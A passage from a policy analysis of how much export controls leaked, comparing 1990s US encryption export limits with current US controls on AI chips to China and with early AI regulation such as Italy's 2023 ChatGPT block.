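The government had more control over companies than over academics. It classed most encryption products as munitions, so a company needed an individual licence to sell them abroad, and getting one could take months. In 1992 the NSA agreed with the software industry to ease the export rules for mass-market programs with keys no longer than 40 bits. Banks and the foreign branches of American firms could usually get stronger encryption, but most other foreign customers were limited to 40-bit keys.

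A key is a string of ones and zeros, so each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In January 1996 a student at MIT found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying keys one after another on a single $83,000 computer, according to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996). The computer tested about 830,000 keys a second. At that speed, trying every key of a given length would have taken the following times.

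| Key length | Number of possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 15 days |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 thousand trillion | About 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 1.3 × 10²⁵ years |

A large organisation could break a 56-bit key in a practical amount of time by buying thousands of faster machines. But even a billion computers like the student's would need about a million times the age of the universe to break a 128-bit key.

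The National Research Council found no technical reason for choosing 40-bit keys and thought the figure was probably a political compromise. Even keys this short could have caused the NSA trouble if enough people had used them. Diffie and Landau explain that interception equipment has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording, so it cannot break each one first.

### Counting foreign products

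Critics said the limits were pointless because foreigners could buy strong encryption elsewhere. Export officials use the term "foreign availability" for whether buyers can get an equivalent of a controlled product from another country. The National Research Council relied on an ongoing survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated that survey, and *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) repeated it long after the limits had ended.

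| Survey | How it found products | Result |
|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, 1996 | The company's survey, plus the Council's own reading of some foreign brochures and manuals | 1,181 products worldwide by March 1996; an earlier count included 450 foreign ones |
| Hoffman and colleagues, 1999 | The earlier database, appeals on mailing lists, trade magazines and web searches | 805 foreign products from 35 countries |
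| Schneier and colleagues, 2016 | An appeal to readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, Wikipedia, app stores and web searches | 865 products, of which 546 were foreign |

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study by Hoffman and colleagues, and two of the researchers worked for a company that sold encryption. But others could check the study's list of products, and nobody seriously disputed that there were hundreds.

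The quality of these foreign products is less clear. Hoffman and colleagues identified only 167 of the 805 as using algorithms stronger than DES. The National Research Council found serious weaknesses just by reading the manuals. One British product accepted a single-character key, and a Danish one restricted the characters in a way that could reduce the effective key length to under 40 bits. But the Council had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average.

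A count also gives a program with ten users the same weight as a web browser with millions. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their browser, email or office software, and those programs were mostly American. A government study in January 1996 found no foreign-made general-purpose software with encryption. So a determined buyer could find strong encryption abroad in 1996, but a typical office worker was unlikely to have it.

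### Did the controls create foreign competitors?

Schneier and colleagues write that the 1999 survey showed the controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of cryptography around the world. The survey could not show this because it did not estimate what availability would have been without the controls. The opposite claim, that the controls created a foreign industry, also lacks an estimate of what would have happened without them.

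Some foreign companies clearly benefited from the controls. Brokat, founded in Germany in 1994, offered banks stronger encryption than Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers gave them. A US government advisory panel credited it with half of the European internet banking market by 1998. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold a product called WebSecure that added 128-bit encryption to the weak export versions of American browsers. WebSecure would have had few buyers if American companies could have exported the full versions. Other firms advertised their freedom from the US rules. Cybernetica in Estonia, for example, promised customers that there were no "political" restrictions on key length.

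Foreign companies would have sold encryption even without the US export controls. Demand grew everywhere as businesses moved onto the internet, and people outside the United States also had the skills to build it. When the US government held an open competition in the late 1990s for a successor to DES, 10 of the 15 designs came from abroad.

Surveys of encryption products listed 963 American and 656 foreign products in December 1997, before the US relaxed its controls in 2000. The foreign share was 41% then and 63% in 2016. If the controls had been the main reason for foreign products, one would expect the share to fall once American companies could compete freely. The comparison is rough because the surveys searched in different ways. The number of foreign products also fell, to 546, and their share rose only because the number of American products fell much further. But very few of the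 products listed in 1999 were still there in 2016, so the later ones were mostly not left over from the years of strict controls.

The controls probably gave some foreign firms an early business opportunity, particularly where customers wanted to strengthen the encryption in an American product, but probably did much less to create the wider industry.

### American encryption made abroad

The case for displacement is stronger where American companies paid for work overseas because of the controls. Hoffman and colleagues report that PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. In early 1996 RSA announced that it would fund Chinese government scientists to develop new encryption software, which might be stronger than anything RSA could easily export from the United States.

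The National Research Council described other legal ways around the controls. An American firm could write a program without encryption and sell the source code to a foreign partner, which added the encryption and sold the result. A foreign company could also buy an American one that already had the technology. The rules covered some development abroad. A large bank complained that its encryption software might fall under US controls if one American citizen worked on it in England. Nobody has counted how much development moved in these ways, so the evidence consists of examples.

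Individuals could get around the controls more easily by exporting code on paper. In 1994 officials let a cryptography textbook leave the country even though it contained complete encryption programs, but they required a licence for a disk of the same programs. Philip Zimmermann had by then written Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated him for more than a year, then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily, and the government did not object. The source code of a later version also left the United States legally on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the thousands of pages, corrected the errors and released a working program.

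Software is a poor target for export controls because a single copy can be duplicated for everyone who wants it. Encryption hardware and the AI chips that the United States now restricts are easier to control because each user needs a physical object that someone has to make and ship.

### How long the controls delayed strong encryption

The intelligence agencies could have accepted much of this criticism, because they were trying to delay the spread of encryption. Senior officials recognised that it would spread eventually whatever they did. The success of the controls therefore depends on how long they delayed that spread, and among whom.

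The National Research Council concluded with good reason that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of encryption worldwide. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States, and the controls clearly limited what American firms could offer. Foreign firms had not filled the gap with popular software with built-in encryption. The leakage rate for such software in the mid-1990s was probably well below 1.

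The controls also held back encryption in the United States, where no law limited it. Selling two versions of a program meant extra work in manufacturing, marketing and support, so many companies made one version weak enough to export. Netscape offered Americans a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption, but most downloaded the more convenient free version, which had to be weak because foreigners could download it too. Microsoft shipped one edition of Windows worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. The FBI told the Council that export controls may well have slowed the spread of encryption at home, and Diffie and Landau think the government came to value this effect at least as much as the effect abroad.

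Although Diffie and Landau opposed the controls and worked for Sun, one of the firms that had to deal with them, they judge that the policy prevented widespread use of encryption for 40 of its 50 years. This probably gives the controls too much credit, because few people outside governments wanted encryption for most of that period. Inman recalled that many high-grade systems eventually came onto the market and there was still "no demand" for them, so less foreign traffic was encrypted than the NSA had feared. In 1996, when few Americans used encryption either, the Council attributed the low use to some combination of the controls and a lack of interest in security.

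No study has measured how long the controls delayed foreign access to strong encryption, but the delay can be roughly estimated for one important product, the web browser. Americans could buy Netscape's 128-bit version by February 1996, while most foreign customers had to wait about four years, until January 2000, for unrestricted exports. The delay was shorter for anyone who used a foreign add-on such as WebSecure.

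The controls did not delay some of the NSA's targets at all. Major powers designed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice, and large corporations could afford to do the same. Smaller companies and poorer governments depended more on what they could buy. The controls therefore worked best on people who did not care enough about secrecy to look for an alternative. This still helped the NSA collect communications in bulk, but it helped much less against enemies who expected to be overheard.

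### Why the government relaxed the rules

In 1996 the National Research Council recommended relaxing the controls gradually and letting companies export 56-bit products. The Clinton administration at first offered only temporary permission, and only to companies that promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the authorities to obtain a user's key. Customers disliked key recovery, and by the time the government dropped this condition in 1998, many of them wanted 128-bit products.

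| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1996 | President Clinton moves most licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department |
| 1997–1998 | Companies may export 56-bit products if they promise to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | The government allows freer export of 56-bit products without that promise |
| January 2000 | Key length largely stops mattering for exports to private customers |
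| July 2000 | Companies no longer need a licence to export to the European Union and several other allies |

Foreign competition was one reason for the change, but Diffie and Landau describe several others. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption. Volunteers around the world were writing open-source software, which anyone could copy and alter, so officials often had no company to hold responsible. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial products, which would not be secure enough as long as manufacturers designed them to meet export rules. The Bernstein case also threatened the legal basis of the controls.

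Congress was losing patience too. In 1999 a bill to loosen the rules passed all five House committees that considered it. A similar Senate bill cleared its committee, but neither bill went further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*. That September, while the House bill was on its way to a vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make similar changes. He was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

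The United States had also tried to get other countries to control encryption exports. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement, decided to lift controls on mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits. American officials hoped that the other members would restrict anything stronger. Then a report for the European Parliament drew attention to ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States and other English-speaking countries. Many Europeans suspected that it was stealing commercial secrets, which gave their governments a reason to want strong encryption for European companies. In June 2000 the European Union announced that it was ending controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, and the United States did much the same a month later.

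Some controls survived. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), officials would still review products before sale, collect reports on exports, and require licenses for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. The remaining controls were closer to the original purpose because they concentrated on the buyers who mattered most to the NSA.

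### FREAK and Logjam

Weak encryption remained in use after the rules that had required it ended. The 1992 rules limited the main key to 40 bits and the public keys that two computers use to agree on it to 512 bits. Public keys need to be much longer than ordinary ones to give the same protection. A browser and a website choose an encryption method each time they connect, so engineers included "export-grade" options on both sides to let American and foreign software work together. After 2000 there was no legal reason to keep these options, but many websites still accepted them, often because nobody had changed the settings.

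By 2015 anyone could rent enough computing power to break a 512-bit key. That year researchers announced two flaws that let an attacker on the same network force a connection to use export-grade keys, even when the browser and the website both supported strong ones. FREAK, announced in March, was a bug in several widely used programs and affected RSA keys. Logjam, announced in May, was a weakness in the design of the web's security protocol and affected the key exchange method that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976.

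University of Michigan researchers found through scans that 36.7% of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable to FREAK when it became public. Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they have different bases. Both count websites that accepted the weak keys, not attacks. A visitor was at risk from FREAK only if their browser also had the bug.

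Many of the websites vulnerable to FREAK were American, including the NSA's public site. Browser makers and website operators fixed the problem largely by refusing export-grade keys, 15 years after the government had stopped requiring them.

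## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the US government has limited sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Developers need tens of thousands of these chips to train a leading AI model. Because chips are physical goods, researchers can estimate how many have been smuggled into China, how many are rented abroad by Chinese companies and how many are made in Chinese factories. Nobody has comparable figures for the limits on pathogen or embryo research. The chip estimates are rough, though, and leave out how many chips China would have bought without the controls.

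### What the rules cover

The controls are meant to limit China's compute, the computing power available to train and run AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs them, said in a later clarification of its October 2023 rules that it was controlling items needed for technologies such as AI "used in military applications". The aim has since widened. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the latest rule, describes an effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for frontier models (the most capable at a given time), whether military or civilian. The controls do not forbid Chinese scientists to do AI research, so a company that trains a good model on fewer chips complies with them, though it may defeat their purpose.

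| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts chips above set limits on speed and on how fast they exchange data, including Nvidia's A100 |
| October 2023 | It extends the limits to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first rule |
| April 2025 | It requires a licence for the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, and sales stop |
| July 2025 | It allows the H20 again, but China then restricts imports |
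| January 2026 | It begins to consider licences for the much faster H200 |
| May 2026 | It confirms that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries are covered too |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad |

The first rule hardly reduced legal sales. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates sales under each rule in H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. In the two years before the controls, China bought A100s equivalent to about 62,000 H100s. In the year after, it bought A800s and H800s equivalent to about 155,000. The A800 and H800 had slower connections between chips but were almost as fast as the chips they replaced.

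The 2023 rule was much stricter. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s under it, equivalent to only 224,000 H100s. That figure somewhat understates the H20's usefulness, because the chip has fast memory and is very good at running trained models.

The Trump administration stopped H20 exports to China but reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December 2025 it announced that it would also allow the H200, the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. Buyers had to keep blacklisted users from accessing the chips, even remotely, according to Morgan Lewis (2026). The chips also had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff.

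Few H200s reached China. *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that a senior Commerce official told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports". The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) puts licensed sales in Nvidia's third quarter at $2.4 billion. That is roughly 100,000 chips at about $25,000 each, a typical price for the similar H100. In November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping H200s to China.

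Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to data centres anywhere that provide companies based in China with compute above a threshold equal to about 750 H100s. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned and the exporter files reports. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

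### The compute gap

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chip designers had sold about 20 million worldwide. A companion article reached the same 2.8 million figure by estimating how much compute China's AI services need, but its author admits that this involved even more guessing.

The United States has far more AI compute than China. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated that if China got no American chips in 2026, legally or otherwise, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute added that year as China would.

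Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been its problem; the ban on advanced chips was. Ren Zhengfei, founder of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, told the state newspaper People's Daily that there was "no need to worry" because Huawei could link many weaker chips together. But Ren was talking about his own products, and TechCentral points out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have spent billions hoarding Nvidia's chips, which suggests that his potential customers were less confident.

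### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is a form of concealment, and nearly all of it counts as displacement, since a company that could buy the chips legally would have little reason to smuggle them. The timing is consistent with this. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese buyers could still get the H800. Industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024.

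The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made the first detailed estimate of AI chip smuggling. Two later estimates, including the one in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), cover all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
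| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its figure for 2024 from CNAS and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling to China in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total to account for undiscovered cases. It also multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The first method depends on the share of smuggling that becomes public, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. A single case can also change the result substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when one large prosecution became public.

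US prosecutors charged people connected to the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. The indictment states only that $510 million worth reached China, though it implies that most of the rest did too. Three other American cases on Epoch AI's list, involving Hao Global, ALX Solutions and Janford Realtor, add up to fewer than 4,000 chips.

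The second-largest item on the list comes from a news report rather than a prosecution. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing processors went to China. Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total, so the estimate of known smuggling depends heavily on two cases that no court has yet decided.

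China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI thinks the gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is large, and investigators already suspected smuggling on this route.

Smuggling seems to grow when the rules tighten. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of banned chips reached China between April and July 2025, when the H20 was unavailable. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled compute tripled from 2024 to 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from smugglers switching to Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwell chips.

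### Training in other countries

Chinese companies could also use chips abroad over the internet, which was generally legal until November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia may not sell to China. Those chips have the computing power of about 37,500 H100s, about 50 times the threshold in the new rule.

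It was also unclear whether Chinese companies could buy the chips for their foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026) traces this apparent loophole to May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce President Biden's worldwide licensing scheme. A year later, the government issued guidance that such purchases still required licences. Crowell & Moring (2026) note that this requirement dates from 2023, so any company that bought chips this way without a licence may have broken a rule already in force.

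ChinaTalk's median estimate of the compute China rents is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its author calls this his most uncertain figure. He asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese customers, and none would tell him. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. The upper figure is a ceiling because it includes all the compute that anyone could rent commercially, and King thinks the true amount is probably near the bottom of the range.

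Long distances don't seem to prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips overseas for large training runs, although ChinaTalk suspects that the delay in sending data would. During training, the chips communicate mainly with one another, and those in a single data centre are close together wherever the customer is. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

ByteDance has hundreds of millions of users outside China and would want data centres near them under any rules, so not all of this is displacement. But the controls are the obvious reason to train a Chinese model in Malaysia on chips that the company cannot buy at home. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened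 abroad.

Chip rental is less of a problem for the US government than smuggling, because the supplier can cut off a renter's access. The November rule is meant to make suppliers do so. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, though some of that would come from the new licences for the five countries rather than from lost Chinese rentals. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that officials will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may punish them with trade restrictions. It is too early to tell whether Chinese customers will leave these data centres, split their work among smaller ones or move to centres that use other companies' chips.

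### Chinese chips

ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies had made chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s, with a range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei made more than three-quarters of the total, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms made the rest.

In September 2026, Epoch AI projected that Huawei would produce about 1.5 million AI chips that year, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025, and that Nvidia would produce 5.9 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's projected output is 880,000 and Nvidia's is 23 million, so Huawei's is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

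Huawei makes up for some of each chip's weakness by connecting 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. The gap between the two companies' chips can also be smaller when a model is answering users, because memory speed often matters more than arithmetic for that work. By Epoch AI's rough prices, Huawei's latest design offers about as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's. But Huawei's software is less mature, so customers get less of the advertised speed.

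Much of Huawei's production has also depended on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart its leading chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean firms Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

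The United States restricts chipmaking machines as well as chips, which has also limited China's ability to make substitutes. Under the cryptography controls, by contrast, a foreign programmer needed only a computer and a textbook to write a rival product. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

### DeepSeek and efficient training

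A company short of chips can also try to use fewer. The best-known example is DeepSeek, which released V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model, R1, a month later. Both performed close to the best American models of the time. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which would cost roughly $5.6 million at rental prices. Many people concluded that the controls had failed, or had backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to become more efficient.

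The $5.6 million figure understates the full cost of the model because it leaves out the cost of buying the chips and, as DeepSeek itself said, earlier research and experiments. Nvidia sold H800s to Chinese customers legally until October 2023, and DeepSeek's 2,048 were less than 2% of those they had bought. V3 therefore shows what a good team could do with chips that the first rule failed to stop, but it is weak evidence of what Chinese companies can do without such chips.

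DeepSeek's later experience suggests that good engineering only partly makes up for worse hardware. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still used Western hardware to generate most of its answers to users. SemiAnalysis also describes adaptations, such as processing many users' requests together.

No one has shown how much of this efficiency the controls caused. American companies also want cheaper training, and they can copy a published method. If both sides use it, the side with more chips can still train the larger model. Efficiency therefore helps China most when it needs a model that is good enough for a particular task, such as finding flaws in military software, whether or not American models are better.

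### How much compute the controls denied China

These estimates allow a rough calculation for the end of 2025, using figures published in 2026. Nobody has published a figure for how many foreign chips China would have bought without the controls, so the calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have bought 20% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. This is twice the share of compute that Epoch AI estimates ended up in China.

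| | Millions of H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips China would have bought (assumed) | 4.00 | 3.00 to 5.00 |
| Minus foreign chips it bought legally | 0.46 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| **Compute denied** | **3.54** | **2.43 to 4.60** |
| Smuggled | 0.66 | 0.29 to 1.60 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60 to 1.80 |
| Made at home | 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.10 |
| **Compute replaced** | **2.59** | **1.45 to 4.50** |
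| **Net loss** | **0.95** | **−2.07 to 3.15** |

By the central estimates, China replaced nearly three-quarters of the compute it was denied (a leakage rate of 0.73) and ended up with about a quarter less compute than it would have had. The ranges for the totals are too wide because they combine the estimates as if all of them were wrong in the same direction. Even so, it is hard to rule out that China had no net loss of compute.

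L depends heavily on the share of the world's chips that China is assumed to have bought without the controls. If that share is 15%, China replaced all the chips it lost to the controls, and L is about 1. If it is 25%, L falls to 0.57. The lower share could be right, because Chinese AI companies have much less revenue to spend. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

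The calculation also treats every rented and home-made chip as a result of the controls, which is surely too many, because Huawei had other reasons to design AI chips and ByteDance had other reasons to rent them abroad. If half of the rented and home-made compute would have existed anyway, L drops to 0.46 and the net loss doubles to 1.9 million. Counting in H100-equivalents also overstates how useful the replacements are, since Nvidia does not service smuggled chips and Huawei's chips run worse software.

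Even with a high leakage rate, the controls could still have significantly limited China's compute relative to that of the United States. Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill, so a chip it could not sell to China usually went to another buyer, most often an American company. The controls have probably changed who owns the world's compute more than they have reduced the total, as their designers intended.

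Rented compute is the largest of the three replacements, so the November rule could matter more than any change since 2023. If it had removed all the rented compute at the end of 2025 and nothing had replaced it, China's net loss would have been about 2 million instead of 0.95 million.

### A lead or a rival industry

Supporters of the export controls think the controls have given the United States a lead over China. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The best evidence for this is that Huawei produces less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia and is short of memory, which the controls make hard to get. But the United States would have had a lead without the controls, because its companies have more money and Nvidia is American. Only any lead beyond that can be attributed to the controls.

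Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that the export controls were building up a competitor. ARPU's *Is Huawei a Real Threat to Nvidia’s AI Empire?* quotes him as saying that Huawei "has got China covered" if the restrictions continue. He was not neutral, since Nvidia stood to gain billions from Chinese sales, but Huawei's business has grown quickly. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Customers would probably have bought fewer Huawei chips if they could have freely bought Nvidia's.

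The events of 2025 and 2026 tested this argument to some extent. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20 and then the H200, Beijing kept most of them out. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia. That supports IFP's view that Beijing will protect its chipmakers whatever the United States does, so American sales would add to China's compute without displacing Huawei. Huang's supporters could answer that China adopted this policy because the controls had shown the danger of depending on an American supplier. Nobody has estimated how large China's chip industry would have been without the controls, and the same gap exists for the foreign encryption firms of the 1990s.

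Both sides could be right at different times. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand, but it also expects Nvidia to get much more out of each unit of memory by then. It does not expect Huawei to close the gap before 2030. For now, Nvidia's lead is much easier to measure than Huawei's growth as a rival. A government should care most about the lead if it expects the next few years to decide the contest, and more about Huawei if it expects a long competition.

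### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese models are much closer to American models than Chinese chips are to American chips. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind.

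Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, Huawei's 25-fold shortfall against Nvidia amounts to a hardware gap of three and a half years. Smuggled and rented chips explain part of the difference between the two gaps. Chinese developers can also read American research, train on the answers of American models and concentrate their compute on a few projects.

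People who think the controls failed point out that a seven-month gap is short, while supporters can reply that there might be no gap at all without the controls. The gap is consistent with both views because nobody knows how large it would have been without the controls. Zero is the wrong baseline, since American companies were ahead before the controls began. The controls also act slowly, because a model released in 2024 could still depend on chips its developer bought legally in 2023.

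The gap also reflects only the best model on each side, and compute matters for more than training. It limits how many people can use a model, how long the model can work on each problem and how many copies can run at once. A country with seven times as much compute as another, roughly the American advantage in chips since 2022, could do far more with an equally good model.

Under the new rule, licence applications from foreign data centres should give the US government its first systematic figures on how much compute Chinese companies rent. If that amount falls sharply in 2027 and the gap between US and Chinese models then widens, that would be much stronger evidence that the controls hold China back than the size of the gap today.

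## What AI rules have moved so far

Besides restricting the chips that AI developers buy, governments have begun to regulate AI models themselves, and a few companies have limited what customers can do with the companies' models. So far, companies have mostly responded to the government rules on models by delaying some products and lobbying for weaker rules, and there is little sign that they have moved their research. But when one company has voluntarily held something back, rivals have offered much the same thing within weeks or months.

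### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced that it was blocking ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The block began the next day and lasted four weeks, until OpenAI responded to those concerns. Because the block came without warning and applied in only one of several similar countries, it is well suited to difference-in-differences analysis.

Economists measured the block's effect on programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first estimate, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), before the block ended, then replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for much longer.

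| Study | GitHub users | Compared with | Period | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | 8,193 | Austria and France | About two weeks | Software releases fell by half for two working days, then recovered |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No clear change in overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 | 88,022 | France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Output fell by 6.4% |

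The estimated 50% fall amounts to roughly a dozen fewer releases a day, because releases of finished software are rare. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation. Italy had about 960 such users, and only about 2.4% of such users published a release on a typical day. Other measures of the same users' output showed no clear change.

The two later studies have conflicting results for beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to correct its mistakes. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT raised beginners' productivity the most. They argue that four days is too short to judge, since programmers design, write and test software over weeks. Both results could be right if losing ChatGPT helped beginners at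 first by removing a distraction, but later left them without a useful tool.

Some Italians looked for a way around the block, usually a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on the first working day and faded over the next three. These points are on Google's relative scale and are not a percentage of all searches. They also looked at Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians using its hard-to-detect entry points rose by about 9%, while the number using ordinary ones hardly changed.

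These figures don't show how many people got back into ChatGPT. Many employers forbid VPNs on work computers, and programmers could still legally use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the block did not cover. But if everyone had quickly found a way around the block or an equally good tool, output probably would not have been lower over the whole four weeks. So if Bonabi and colleagues are right, the leakage rate was probably below 1. Leakage also mattered less than it would for a dangerous technology, because the authority wanted OpenAI to handle personal data differently and did not object to Italians using AI.

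### Products delayed or withheld in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, the companies made 11% of these releases later than in the United States or not at all. The share was 7% in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

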